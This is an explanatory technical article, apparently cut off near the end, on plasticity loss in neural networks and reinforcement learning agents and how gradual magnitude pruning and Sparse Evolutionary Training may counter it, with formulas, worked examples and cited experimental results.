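# Sparse Training as a Way to Keep Neural Networks Learning: Gradual Magnitude Pruning and Sparse Evolutionary Training

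## Why networks stop learning, and what a sparse network is

Sparse training is a family of methods for training neural networks that lack many of their possible connections. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that training adjusts. An ordinary network is dense, meaning it has every connection its layers allow. Gradual magnitude pruning, a well-known sparse training method, starts with a dense network and removes the weights closest to zero on a schedule. Another, Sparse Evolutionary Training, keeps the number of connections low throughout, replacing weak ones with new ones chosen at random. Engineers mostly wanted these methods to produce smaller networks that need less computation. Researchers have since reported that in long training runs on changing data, some sparse networks keep learning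 when dense ones stall.

The name for the stall is plasticity loss. Plasticity is a network's capacity, from its current state, to learn from new data or new targets, and plasticity loss is the decline of that capacity during training. The usual test compares the network with a newly initialised one. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, turned the comparison into a definition that covers several earlier ones. Leaving out some of its generality, it reads

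$$\text{plasticity loss} = L_{\text{new}}\big(\text{Train}(\theta_{\text{old}})\big) - L_{\text{new}}\big(\text{Train}(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights after earlier training, $\theta_{\text{fresh}}$ is a set of random starting weights, and Train is the training procedure on the new task, which is the same in both cases. $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error that remains on the new task after this training. A positive result means that starting from random weights leaves less error than starting from the old ones.

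The result of this test depends on how long the network trains. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that declining plasticity often appears as slower learning rather than a worse final result, so a long training run can hide it. The choice of task also matters. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that measuring how well the network learns each task in its training sequence works only if the tasks are equally hard. The alternative is to pause periodically and train a copy of the network on a separate probe task.

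### Forgetting and overfitting are different problems

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, gave a small example with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They assigned the images random labels and trained a network with two hidden layers to memorise them. After a fixed amount of training, they drew new random labels and continued training from the current weights, and they repeated this several times. A fresh network can memorise any one of these labellings perfectly, but this network soon performed at a trivial level.

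Neither catastrophic forgetting nor overfitting explains this. Catastrophic forgetting means that training on a second task ruins performance on the first, but here the first task was a list of random labels with no further use. A network that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on others, but this one failed on the examples it was training on.

The cause was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A gradient lists, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little. The common optimiser Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. When the labels change, the error jumps and the gradients jump with it. With its default settings, Adam updates the numerator faster than the denominator, so the next steps are far too large. These steps left most of the network's neurons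 dead. The neurons were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A dead ReLU outputs zero for every example, so it passes no gradient to its incoming weights and tends to stay dead.

Two changes to Adam's settings fixed the problem in this network, so although it illustrates plasticity loss clearly, it is a poor general explanation. Lyle and colleagues also found that plasticity loss often occurs without any such saturated neurons.

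Plasticity loss is sometimes harder to distinguish from overfitting. Klein and colleagues describe work in which networks previously trained on changing data still fitted their new training set well and did worse only on test data. Some researchers count that as plasticity loss too. When reading any result, it helps to check whether the network lost the ability to fit new data or to generalise from it.

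### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. The total reward it collects in an episode is its return. Many agents contain a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The estimate is written $Q(s,a)$. Nobody can supply the correct value, so the agent constructs a target from the reward $r$ it just received and its own estimate for the next situation $s'$:

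$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\bar\theta$ is a delayed copy of the network's weights. The target is called bootstrapped because it depends on the network's own estimate.

The deep Q-network (DQN), an agent known for playing Atari games, has only a value network and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic agents, such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which is common in simulated robotics, use an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate how much reward will follow. Both DQN and SAC store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per step in the environment. DQN normally makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and SAC makes one per step. In principle, a higher ratio lets an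 agent learn more from each experience.

The agent's behaviour determines which situations it meets, so the training data change whenever it improves. The targets also change because they contain the network's own estimates, and Lyle and colleagues note that this happens even if behaviour and data stay fixed. A network that classifies photographs normally trains on fixed data with fixed targets.

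An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to plasticity, such as never finding the rewarding parts of a game. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this by reusing a failing agent's data. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run, at nine updates per step, and it did badly. A freshly initialised agent given the same replay buffer learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the old network could no longer learn from them. In a more extreme test, they collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

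Nikishin and colleagues interpreted these results as overfitting to early experience, which they called the primacy bias. Klein and colleagues report that later work has mostly moved from this explanation to ones based on measurable states of the network, such as dead neurons and growing weights.

A year later, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) published the best-known demonstration over a long sequence of games, *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Rainbow, a highly tuned descendant of DQN, on a repeating cycle of Atari games. It played each game for 20 million frames and kept its weights and replay buffer at every switch. Rainbow did reasonably well on its first visits. On most games, it then learned more slowly with each return visit and usually reached a lower final score, and on some games it eventually stopped improving at all. An agent that forgot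 everything between visits but could still learn would have reached its first-visit score every time.

The network had also changed internally. Although the error was large on the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights moved only 20% as far as on the first visit, compared with 75% for an agent that had played only Alien. In the network's layers that estimate value, fewer than 1% of neurons still produced a non-zero output.

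Abbas and colleagues then replaced the ReLUs with CReLU, a variant that passes both a signal and its negative through a ReLU, so that one of the two is almost always active. The modified agent matched or beat its first-visit scores on return visits. It still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it, which clearly separates forgetting from plasticity loss.

Abbas and colleagues did only five runs per setting because each took up to 50 days, and they call their results demonstrative. The results do not show that every agent must fail this way. When the change was milder, between variants of a single game, Rainbow lost plasticity in Breakout, relearned faster in Freeway, and kept its plasticity in all but one variant of Space Invaders.

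### Indicators of lost plasticity

Training a copy of the network on a probe task is expensive, so most studies track cheaper signs. The most common is the share of dormant neurons, from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Let $a_i$ be the average size of neuron $i$'s output over a sample of inputs, ignoring sign, in a layer of $H$ neurons. The neuron's dormancy score is

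$$s_i = \frac{a_i}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} a_k}$$

and the neuron is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a chosen threshold. Take a layer of four neurons with average outputs of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mean is 2, so the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.1 only the last neuron is dormant, one in four. (Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1. With their formula they average 1.) The score is relative: if all four outputs shrank tenfold, it would not change. It also misses neurons stuck at a high output, which are just as useless for telling inputs apart.

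Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons in DQN rises steadily during training, and faster at higher replay ratios. They then tested whether changing data or changing targets was responsible. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the share fell over time; when they shuffled the labels during training, it rose, with a jump at every shuffle. It also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not when they also fixed the targets. These results point to changing targets more than changing data. Klein and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that changing data matters more, because new labels should in theory require changes only to the output layer.

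Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's features use. One feeds the network a batch of inputs, collects the layer's outputs in a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which give the strength of each direction. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) linked a falling rank to poor performance in agents with bootstrapped targets. Its measure is the smallest number of directions that together make up nearly all of the total:

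$$\text{srank}_\delta = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i} \geq 1-\delta\Big\}$$

with $\delta$ typically 0.01. Papers do not agree on the computation. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, a software benchmark for plasticity research, call nearly this same quantity the stable rank. They reserve "effective rank" for $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is each singular value's share of the total. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count the singular values above a fixed threshold. For singular values of 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05 the first method gives 3, the second about 2.5, and the third, with a threshold of 1, gives 2. Multiply every feature by ten and the third answer becomes 3 while the others stay put. A rank from one paper is therefore hard to set beside a rank from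 another.

The gradient norm, $\sqrt{\sum_p g_p^2}$ over the gradients $g_p$ of all weights, measures the strength of the learning signal. If it shrinks while the error stays high, the network has stopped responding to the error. Because the gradients are squared, a few large ones can dominate the norm, and in the Atari experiments it fell less than the number of non-zero gradients did. The weight norm, $\sqrt{\sum_p w_p^2}$, tends to grow in networks that lose plasticity. Comparing it between sparse and dense networks needs care because a sparse network has fewer terms in the sum.

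Gradient covariance compares the weight changes that different training examples call for. For examples $i$ and $j$ with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$,

$$C[i,j] = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

which is really the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means that learning from one example also helps with the other. Near 0 the two hardly affect each other, and a negative value is gradient interference: progress on one example undoes progress on the other.

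The last group of measurements concerns curvature, or how sharply the error bends as the weights change. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use the trace of the Fisher information matrix as a proxy for curvature. The trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to its outputs. As a sensible default, they treat all their indicators as correlates of plasticity and claim no causal role for them.

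### The usual remedies

Sparse training is often compared with four simpler treatments. Reset, from Nikishin and colleagues, periodically reinitialises the last layers of a network, or the whole network if it is small, and keeps the replay buffer so that the agent can relearn quickly. ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, reinitialises only dormant neurons. It draws new incoming weights for them and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes at that moment. Weight decay keeps the weights small by adding a penalty to the training error proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the inputs to a layer's neurons, for each example, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned adjustment.

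Layer normalisation also makes the neurons in a layer depend on one another, and *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that this lets gradients reach a neuron that would otherwise be stuck. However, in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), a network with layer normalisation still lost plasticity in all ten runs on Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of two-class image problems, with a gap of 17.8 percentage points.

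### Masks, and other things that go by the name of sparse

A mask is a table of zeros and ones, one entry per possible connection, that records which connections are present. If $W$ holds a layer's weights and $M$ its mask, the network computes with

$$W_{\text{eff}} = M \odot W$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Sparsity is the fraction of possible connections that are absent. A layer that links 512 neurons to 512 others has 262,144 possible connections, and 90% sparsity leaves about 26,000. One figure for the whole network can conceal large differences between layers, since many methods thin big layers more than small ones. The mask may stay the same from start to finish, as in static sparse training, or change along the way.

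A zero in the mask holds a weight at zero, whereas an unmasked weight that happens to be zero can change during training. Ma and colleagues compare their fixed masks with SparseInit, which sets most weights to zero at the start but doesn't mask them, so the network becomes denser as it learns.

Sparse connections are also different from sparse activations. A network can lack 90% of its connections and still have every neuron active, because pruning single weights leaves the neurons in place. Rainbow's network in the Atari experiments had all its connections, but nearly all the neurons in its value layers were inactive. When Abbas and colleagues write that the network's activations became sparser, they are describing the problem that sparse training is meant to fix.

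Activations can be sparse by design, too. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, treats sparsity that varies from one example to the next as a separate category. Mixtures of experts are closely related. They divide part of a network into sub-networks, called experts, and a router sets how much each expert contributes to a given input. In many versions only a few experts run for each input, though each expert can itself be dense. Mixtures of experts can also be pruned, as Todorov and colleagues do with agents built this way.

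### An odd cure

Hoefler and colleagues collect evidence that networks with far more weights than they need are easier to train by gradient descent, along with some theory that explains why. This suggests that a network losing its ability to learn should get more weights, so removing them seems like a strange remedy. Pruning doesn't even replace the weights it removes, as Reset and ReDo do.

Lyle and colleagues draw a distinction that resolves part of the puzzle. Capacity is the range of functions a network could represent with the right weights, and plasticity is its ability to reach those functions by training from its current weights. A network with a billion weights but no responsive neurons has enormous capacity and cannot learn. Sokar and colleagues also found that deleting dormant neurons during training did not hurt the agent's performance, so some of the capacity in a failing network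 is unused.

But deleting idle parts only explains why pruning might do no harm. Gradual magnitude pruning and Sparse Evolutionary Training both remove small weights regardless of whether a neuron is dormant, so they also remove weights from working neurons. Ma and colleagues remove connections at random before training can cause any problems, and their large sparse networks still outperform dense ones of the same size.

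## Gradual magnitude pruning: removing small weights on a schedule

Gradual magnitude pruning (GMP) comes from work on fitting neural networks onto phones. In *To prune, or not to prune*, Zhu and Gupta (2017) compared small dense networks with large networks pruned to the same number of weights, and found that the pruned networks performed better. MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones, reached 61.8% accuracy after they removed 90% of its weights, while a dense MobileNet with equally few weights reached 50.6%. Researchers in reinforcement learning later adopted their pruning method almost unchanged.

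### The algorithm

1. Train the dense network as usual until step $t_{\text{start}}$.
2. Look up the sparsity $s_t$ that the schedule gives for the current step.
3. Sort the weights by size, ignoring their sign, and mask the smallest until a fraction $s_t$ of the connections is absent.
4. Train on with the mask in place, so that the surviving weights can adjust.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $t_{\text{end}}$, then freeze the mask and train the sparse network for the rest of the run.

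Zhu and Gupta tried gaps of 100 to 1,000 training steps between prunings and found almost no difference in the result. For a network that starts fully dense and has a target sparsity of $s_F$, their schedule is

$$s_t = s_F\big(1 - (1 - u)^3\big), \qquad u = \frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $u$ is the fraction of the pruning window that has passed, from 0 to 1. Because of the cube, pruning starts at three times its average speed and slows to a stop. Zhu and Gupta reasoned that the network has many redundant connections at first but few once it has been thinned.

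For an example, take the settings common in Atari experiments. Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pruned from 20% to 80% of the way through training. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, kept that window, usually with a target of 95% and 40 million frames of play. Pruning then runs from frame 8 million to frame 32 million. A network with a million weights shrinks as follows, with a straight-line schedule for comparison:

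| Frames | Sparsity | Weights left | Weights left, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 14 million | 54.9% | 450,781 | 762,500 |
| 20 million | 83.1% | 168,750 | 525,000 |
| 26 million | 93.5% | 64,844 | 287,500 |
| 32 million | 95% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The cubic schedule removes 549,219 weights in the first quarter of the pruning window and 14,844 in the last. As a share of the weights present at the start of each quarter, it removes 55%, 63%, 62% and 23%. The linear schedule removes 24%, 31%, 45% and 83%, so it makes its largest proportional cut in the last quarter, when the network is already sparse.

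*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two curves on OPT-125M, a small language model, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 70% sparsity, perplexity was 30.77 with the cubic schedule and 31.64 with the straight line. At 90%, it was 43.84 and 47.51. The cubic schedule therefore helps, but a straight line doesn't ruin the model.

### Gradually or all at once

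Before GMP, a common approach was to train a network fully, remove some of the smallest weights, retrain it, and repeat, which takes several rounds of training. One-shot pruning takes less computation because it removes all the weights to be pruned at once, sometimes with retraining afterwards.

One-shot pruning does well at moderate sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared one-shot and gradual pruning on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, with the same amount of recovery training. At 50% sparsity, one-shot pruning was marginally better on one test text, with a perplexity of 6.54 against 6.66 for gradual pruning. At 90%, it was much worse, at 34.17 against 20.98. Splitting the removal into just four stages achieved most of the improvement over one-shot pruning, with a perplexity of 22.04.

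These were single runs in which only a small share of the surviving weights could adapt, which might have put one-shot pruning at a disadvantage. But Jang and colleagues trained all the surviving weights and saw the same pattern, with a gap of 0.01 at 70% sparsity, about 2.5 at 90% and 8.68 at 99%.

Both teams started from trained language models and scored weights by more than their size, so they tested only the gradual removal part of GMP. *WaveNet-Style Guitar Amplifier Model Pruning for Real-Time iOS Deployment* (2026) is closer to the original method. It gradually pruned a network that imitates a guitar amplifier, removing weights by size during training. This preserved accuracy up to high sparsity, whereas with one-shot pruning accuracy collapsed well before 90% sparsity.

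Gradual pruning can also reduce accuracy. When Zhu and Gupta gradually removed 87.5% of the weights from the image classifier InceptionV3, its accuracy nearly collapsed partway through, then recovered almost as quickly. The pruned network finished with the correct label among its top five guesses 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the dense network.

### Lottery tickets

GMP produces a mask and a set of trained weights, and it isn't obvious which of the two matters. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a dense network contains small subnetworks that could have learned the task alone if they kept their original starting weights. They called such a subnetwork a winning lottery ticket. To find one, they trained and pruned a network, reset the surviving weights to their starting values (a step known as rewinding), and trained again with the mask fixed. This procedure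 worked on small image problems.

Rewinding failed on larger networks. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) retrained ResNet-50, a large image classifier, and a translation model using masks from GMP, at sparsities from 50% to 98%. Rewound networks never matched networks that GMP had trained and pruned together. Neither did networks with the same masks and new random weights, even with twice the training steps, and the shortfall grew with sparsity. Similarly, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the rewound network did worse than the dense one on Atari.

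So the final pattern of connections alone can't explain GMP's results. The surviving weights seem to benefit from having trained alongside the weights that GMP later removed.

### Which weights compete with each other

Zhu and Gupta rank weights within each layer and give every pruned layer the same sparsity, which leaves small layers with very few weights. The first layer of ResNet-50 holds only 0.037% of the network's weights, and Gale and colleagues found that at 98% sparsity it had 188 left, on average fewer than three for each feature it computes. They then kept that layer dense, pruned the last layer to only 80%, and trained for 1.5 times as long. At 80% overall sparsity, the network reached 76.52% accuracy, compared with 76.69% for the dense network. Some of the improvement over uniform sparsity may be due to the longer training.

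One could instead rank all the network's weights in a single list, so that layers with many large weights keep more of them. But typical weight sizes differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance. Jang and colleagues found that pruning OPT-125M from a single list removed nearly all the weights in some attention layers, which move information between words, at an overall sparsity of only 70%. At 90%, perplexity was worse with one list (54.79) than with a list per layer (47.62). A layer that loses all its weights passes no information forward and no gradient back, so learning stops unless the network has a path around it.

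Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) report an even worse case in *JaxPruner*, which describes a software library for sparsity research. They pruned the language model T5 to 80% sparsity. The dense model's prediction error was 2.57, compared with 2.98 after ranking weights per layer, 3.28 after removing weights at random, and 5.68 after ranking all weights in a single list. The single list did far worse than random removal even though they had rescaled each layer's weights before comparing them. On ResNet-50 and on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the two rankings performed about equally. Ranking per layer, with exceptions for very small layers, looks like the safer default.

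### Whether a removed weight can return

Published descriptions of GMP disagree on whether masked weights receive updates. Zhu and Gupta write that they do not, while Gale and colleagues write that they do and can become active again.

Whether a pruned weight can return depends on what the software stores. If it keeps the weight's old value behind the mask, the weight can return once enough of the remaining weights have shrunk below that value in magnitude. If it overwrites the value with zero, the weight stays at the bottom of the magnitude ranking. JaxPruner, which Obando-Ceron and colleagues used, applies the mask to the stored weights after each update, so its removals should be permanent.

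Lee, Park and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps updating every weight, including the pruned ones, but uses only the largest at each step. With the same schedule at 80% sparsity, it did better than ordinary GMP on T5 (2.71 against 2.98) and on an image transformer (74.42% against 73.43%), but worse on ResNet-50 (73.74% against 75.48%). So with fixed data, letting weights return has no consistent advantage. This may be different in reinforcement learning, where the data keep changing. Graesser and colleagues warn that a mask chosen at the first step may not stay a good one under those conditions, and the same concern applies to any permanent removal of weights.

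### Size as a stand-in for importance

A weight's size is a useful guide to whether it can be removed. When Lee, Park and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity, removing the smallest weights gave an accuracy of 75.48%, compared with 70.31% for removing weights at random.

But a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. A weight's size can also be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change how the weights rank by size.

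A more direct measure estimates how much the error would rise without the weight. Near the end of training, when gradients are small, the rise from removing weight $w_i$ is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the error in the direction of that weight. Ranking by size amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same for every weight. Jang and colleagues estimated it from the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps anyway. At 90% sparsity, with a separate ranking for each layer, this lowered OPT-125M's perplexity from 47.62 to 44.49. Randrianantenaina and colleagues multiplied each weight's size by its average absolute gradient. That made almost no difference at 50% sparsity, but at 90% perplexity was 20.98, against 32.64 with size alone.

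More complex scores don't always work better than weight size. In the JaxPruner experiments, a gradient-based score did slightly worse than size on ResNet-50 and worse than random removal on T5. Gale and colleagues ran more than 4,000 experiments and found that pruning by size generally did about as well as two more elaborate methods, though one of them did better on ResNet-50 at the highest sparsities. Size is a crude criterion, but it works well enough at moderate sparsity and takes almost no computation.

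Weight decay changes what size means. With learning rate $\eta$, decay strength $\lambda$ and gradient $g$, a step of plain gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same factor, so on its own it doesn't change their ranking by magnitude. The ranking changes because gradients from the training examples counteract the decay for some weights, while weights that get no gradient shrink towards zero.

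The incoming weights of a dead ReLU get no gradient, so without weight decay they stay as large as they were when the neuron died. GMP may then keep them and remove smaller weights that the network still uses. With weight decay, the dead neuron's weights shrink until GMP removes them. How well GMP removes dead neurons therefore depends partly on weight decay, an optimiser setting separate from pruning.

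### When to start and when to stop

A new network's weights are random, so their ranking by magnitude is random too. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) allows for a warm-up without pruning for this reason, and Zhu and Gupta begin pruning after a few passes through the data or start from a trained network. They also tie the schedule to the learning rate, which usually falls during training. If pruning happens while the rate is very high, the weights haven't settled, and if it happens when the rate is very low, the remaining weights change too little to repair the damage.

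*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 pruning schedules on language models trained from scratch. Pruning between 25% and 75% of the way through the training computation came close to the best result across the sparsities and training lengths tested. This window is close to the 20% to 80% used in reinforcement learning.

But agents learn less predictably than language models, and a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to their progress. *GST* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a method for compressing agents while they train, raises the sparsity only when the agent's reward beats its previous best. In their comparison, GMP with a schedule set to reach the same compression lost a little reward on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and a lot on the harder Humanoid. These results cover only two environments, but they suggest that GMP can prune an agent before training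 has established which weights it needs.

Setting $t_{\text{end}}$ in the schedule also requires knowing how long training will last. Obando-Ceron and colleagues adjusted it when they changed the length of a run. If an agent faces an endless stream of tasks, $t_{\text{end}}$ can't be set at 80% of training because training has no fixed length. After $t_{\text{end}}$ the mask never changes again, so GMP becomes static sparse training.

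### Why it saves little computation

GMP begins with the full dense network, so the computer needs enough memory for all of it. Masking doesn't reduce the computation in later steps either, because the usual software keeps the removed weights in the matrices as zeros and the processor still multiplies by them. Lee, Park and colleagues found that the masks themselves raised peak memory by 3.9% in one image transformer, or by 0.32% when compressed. According to Graesser and colleagues, this kind of pruning takes at least as many resources as dense training.

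Hardware that skipped every zero would help less than the final sparsity suggests. In the Atari example, the network is fully dense for the first fifth of training, keeps 28.75% of its weights on average during the pruning window, and has 5% for the last fifth. The average over the whole run is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.2875 + 0.2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.38$$

So even ideal hardware would do 38% of the dense network's multiplications during training, compared with 5% for a network that was 95% sparse from the first step. Current processors are far from that ideal because scattered zeros make memory access irregular. The savings come after training, when Jang and colleagues, using software written for sparse matrices, ran a 95% sparse LLaMA-2-7B 3.23 times as fast as the dense model in about a sixth of the memory.

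## Sparse Evolutionary Training: dropping and regrowing connections

Unlike GMP, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET) starts with a sparse network and keeps replacing its weakest connections with new random ones during training. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. Its name comes from an analogy with evolution, since dropping weak connections resembles natural selection and adding random ones resembles mutation.

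### The algorithm

1. Give each layer a random mask that leaves only a small share of its connections.
2. Train the remaining weights for one epoch, a full pass through the training data.
3. In each layer, drop the fraction $\zeta$ of connections whose weights are closest to zero.
4. Grow the same number of new connections at random positions in that layer.
5. Repeat from step 2. After the last epoch, drop connections but don't grow any.

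Mocanu and colleagues also tried other choices for step 3. Dropping connections at random greatly reduced accuracy, and repeatedly dropping the largest weights left the network no better than guessing.

The random mask in step 1 follows a rule named after the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, who studied graphs with random links. In a layer that links $n_{\text{in}}$ neurons to $n_{\text{out}}$ others, each possible connection is present with probability

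$$p = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the overall sparsity. With $\varepsilon = 20$ and 1,000 neurons on each side, $p$ is 0.04, so the layer keeps about 40,000 of its million possible connections. With $\zeta = 0.3$, each cycle replaces 12,000 of them.

Small layers end up denser than large ones under this rule:

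| Layer | Possible connections | Kept with $\varepsilon = 20$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

The number of connections kept grows with the sum of the two layer sizes, while the number possible grows with their product. In the three square layers, every neuron receives 40 connections on average, which is 40% of 100 possible inputs but only 0.4% of 10,000. The rule therefore protects the small layers that uniform pruning can leave with almost no weights. Liu, Mocanu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sparse evolutionary Deep Learning with over one million artificial neurons* that a layer's shape matters too. A 100 × 10,000 layer has the same million possible connections as a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, but it keeps 20% of them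 instead of 4%.

Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, extended the rule to convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. For filters of width $w$ and height $h$, with $n_{\text{in}}$ input and $n_{\text{out}}$ output channels, the share of weights kept is proportional to

$$\frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + w + h}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}\, w\, h}$$

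This version is called ERK, for Erdős–Rényi-Kernel. For layers with 64 input and 64 output channels, it makes a layer of 1 × 1 filters 8.7 times as dense as a layer of 3 × 3 filters. ERK improves accuracy but requires more computation. In one comparison on ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity, it raised accuracy from 72.0% to 73.0% but more than doubled the computation needed to classify an image, from 10% to 24% of what the dense network needs.

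### The first experiments

Mocanu and colleagues tested SET on 15 datasets, 11 of them with unsupervised models. Their clearest classification result came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made only the fully connected layers of a convolutional network sparse, which left the network with about 4% of its connections. The dense network reached 87.48% accuracy, a static sparse network 88.26%, and SET 90.02%. The dense network overfitted slightly, so having fewer weights probably explains part of SET's gain over it. The static network had equally few weights, so SET's 1.76-point lead over that network seems to come from moving the connections.

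A network without convolutions reached 74.84% accuracy on the same photographs with about 0.3 million weights. The best published network of that type had reached 78.62%, with 12 million weights and extra training beforehand. On HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, SET reached 78.47% with about 90,000 weights, while one of the best published networks reached 78.54% with three times as many.

These results are good evidence that a network can be sparse throughout training and still perform well, but weaker evidence that SET beats dense training in general. The accuracies reported for the convolutional networks are the highest reached at any point during training, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates, and the networks were small even for the time.

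### What happens to a new connection

Liu, Mocanu and colleagues gave new connections small random weights. Evci and colleagues started them at zero, so that growing a connection doesn't change the network's output, and found that random values or small steps along the gradient worked no better. A weight at zero can still learn, because its gradient depends on the output of the neuron it comes from and the error signal at the neuron it leads to. If either neuron is dead, the gradient is zero, the weight stays at zero and the next cycle drops it, so growing connections at zero doesn't revive dead neurons by itself.

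The optimiser causes a less obvious problem. Adam's running averages of a weight's gradient and of its square both start at zero, and Adam compensates by scaling them up early in training. When a connection appears late in training, its averages are zero but the compensation has worn off. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient $g$ and Adam's usual settings, the size of its first step is

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.16\,\eta$$

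however small the gradient is. If the gradient then stays the same, the tenth step is about 6.5 times the learning rate. The same imbalance between Adam's two averages killed the neurons in Lyle and colleagues' random-label experiment.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found this problem when they trained language models with SET. The error jumped after each mask update and then slowly fell back. It didn't jump when they dropped connections without growing any, and the jumps shrank or disappeared when they preserved Adam's averages for the regrown weights. To fix the problem, they give each new weight its own step counter, which restores the compensation, and raise its learning rate from zero over ten steps.

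Xiao and colleagues tested the remedy on a model with 350 million weights at 90% sparsity. Perplexity was 27.44 for a static sparse network and 28.96 for ordinary SET. The remedy alone brought SET to 27.67, slightly worse than the static network. Adding a higher learning rate brought it to 25.85. But they adjusted the learning rate only for the dynamic methods, so this result doesn't show that moving connections beats a fixed mask.

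Mocanu and colleagues trained their classifiers by gradient descent with momentum, where a new weight's first steps are small. Reinforcement learning agents mostly use Adam, which can make those first steps too large. This is one possible reason when SET does badly in an agent, and it can be fixed.

New connections also need time to grow. They start near zero, and the next mask update drops the weights nearest zero, so a connection that hasn't grown by then is removed before it can be useful. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, varied the interval between mask updates on several image classifiers. Shortening the interval improved accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell rapidly. With only 10 or 30 training steps between updates, some networks did much worse than networks with fixed masks. The best interval varies between setups.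 Evci and colleagues got their best results with 100 steps and batches of 4,096 images, while Liu, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 to 4,000 steps with much smaller batches.

The original SET keeps $\zeta$ constant. Many later versions reduce it along a cosine curve:

$$\zeta_t = \frac{\zeta}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

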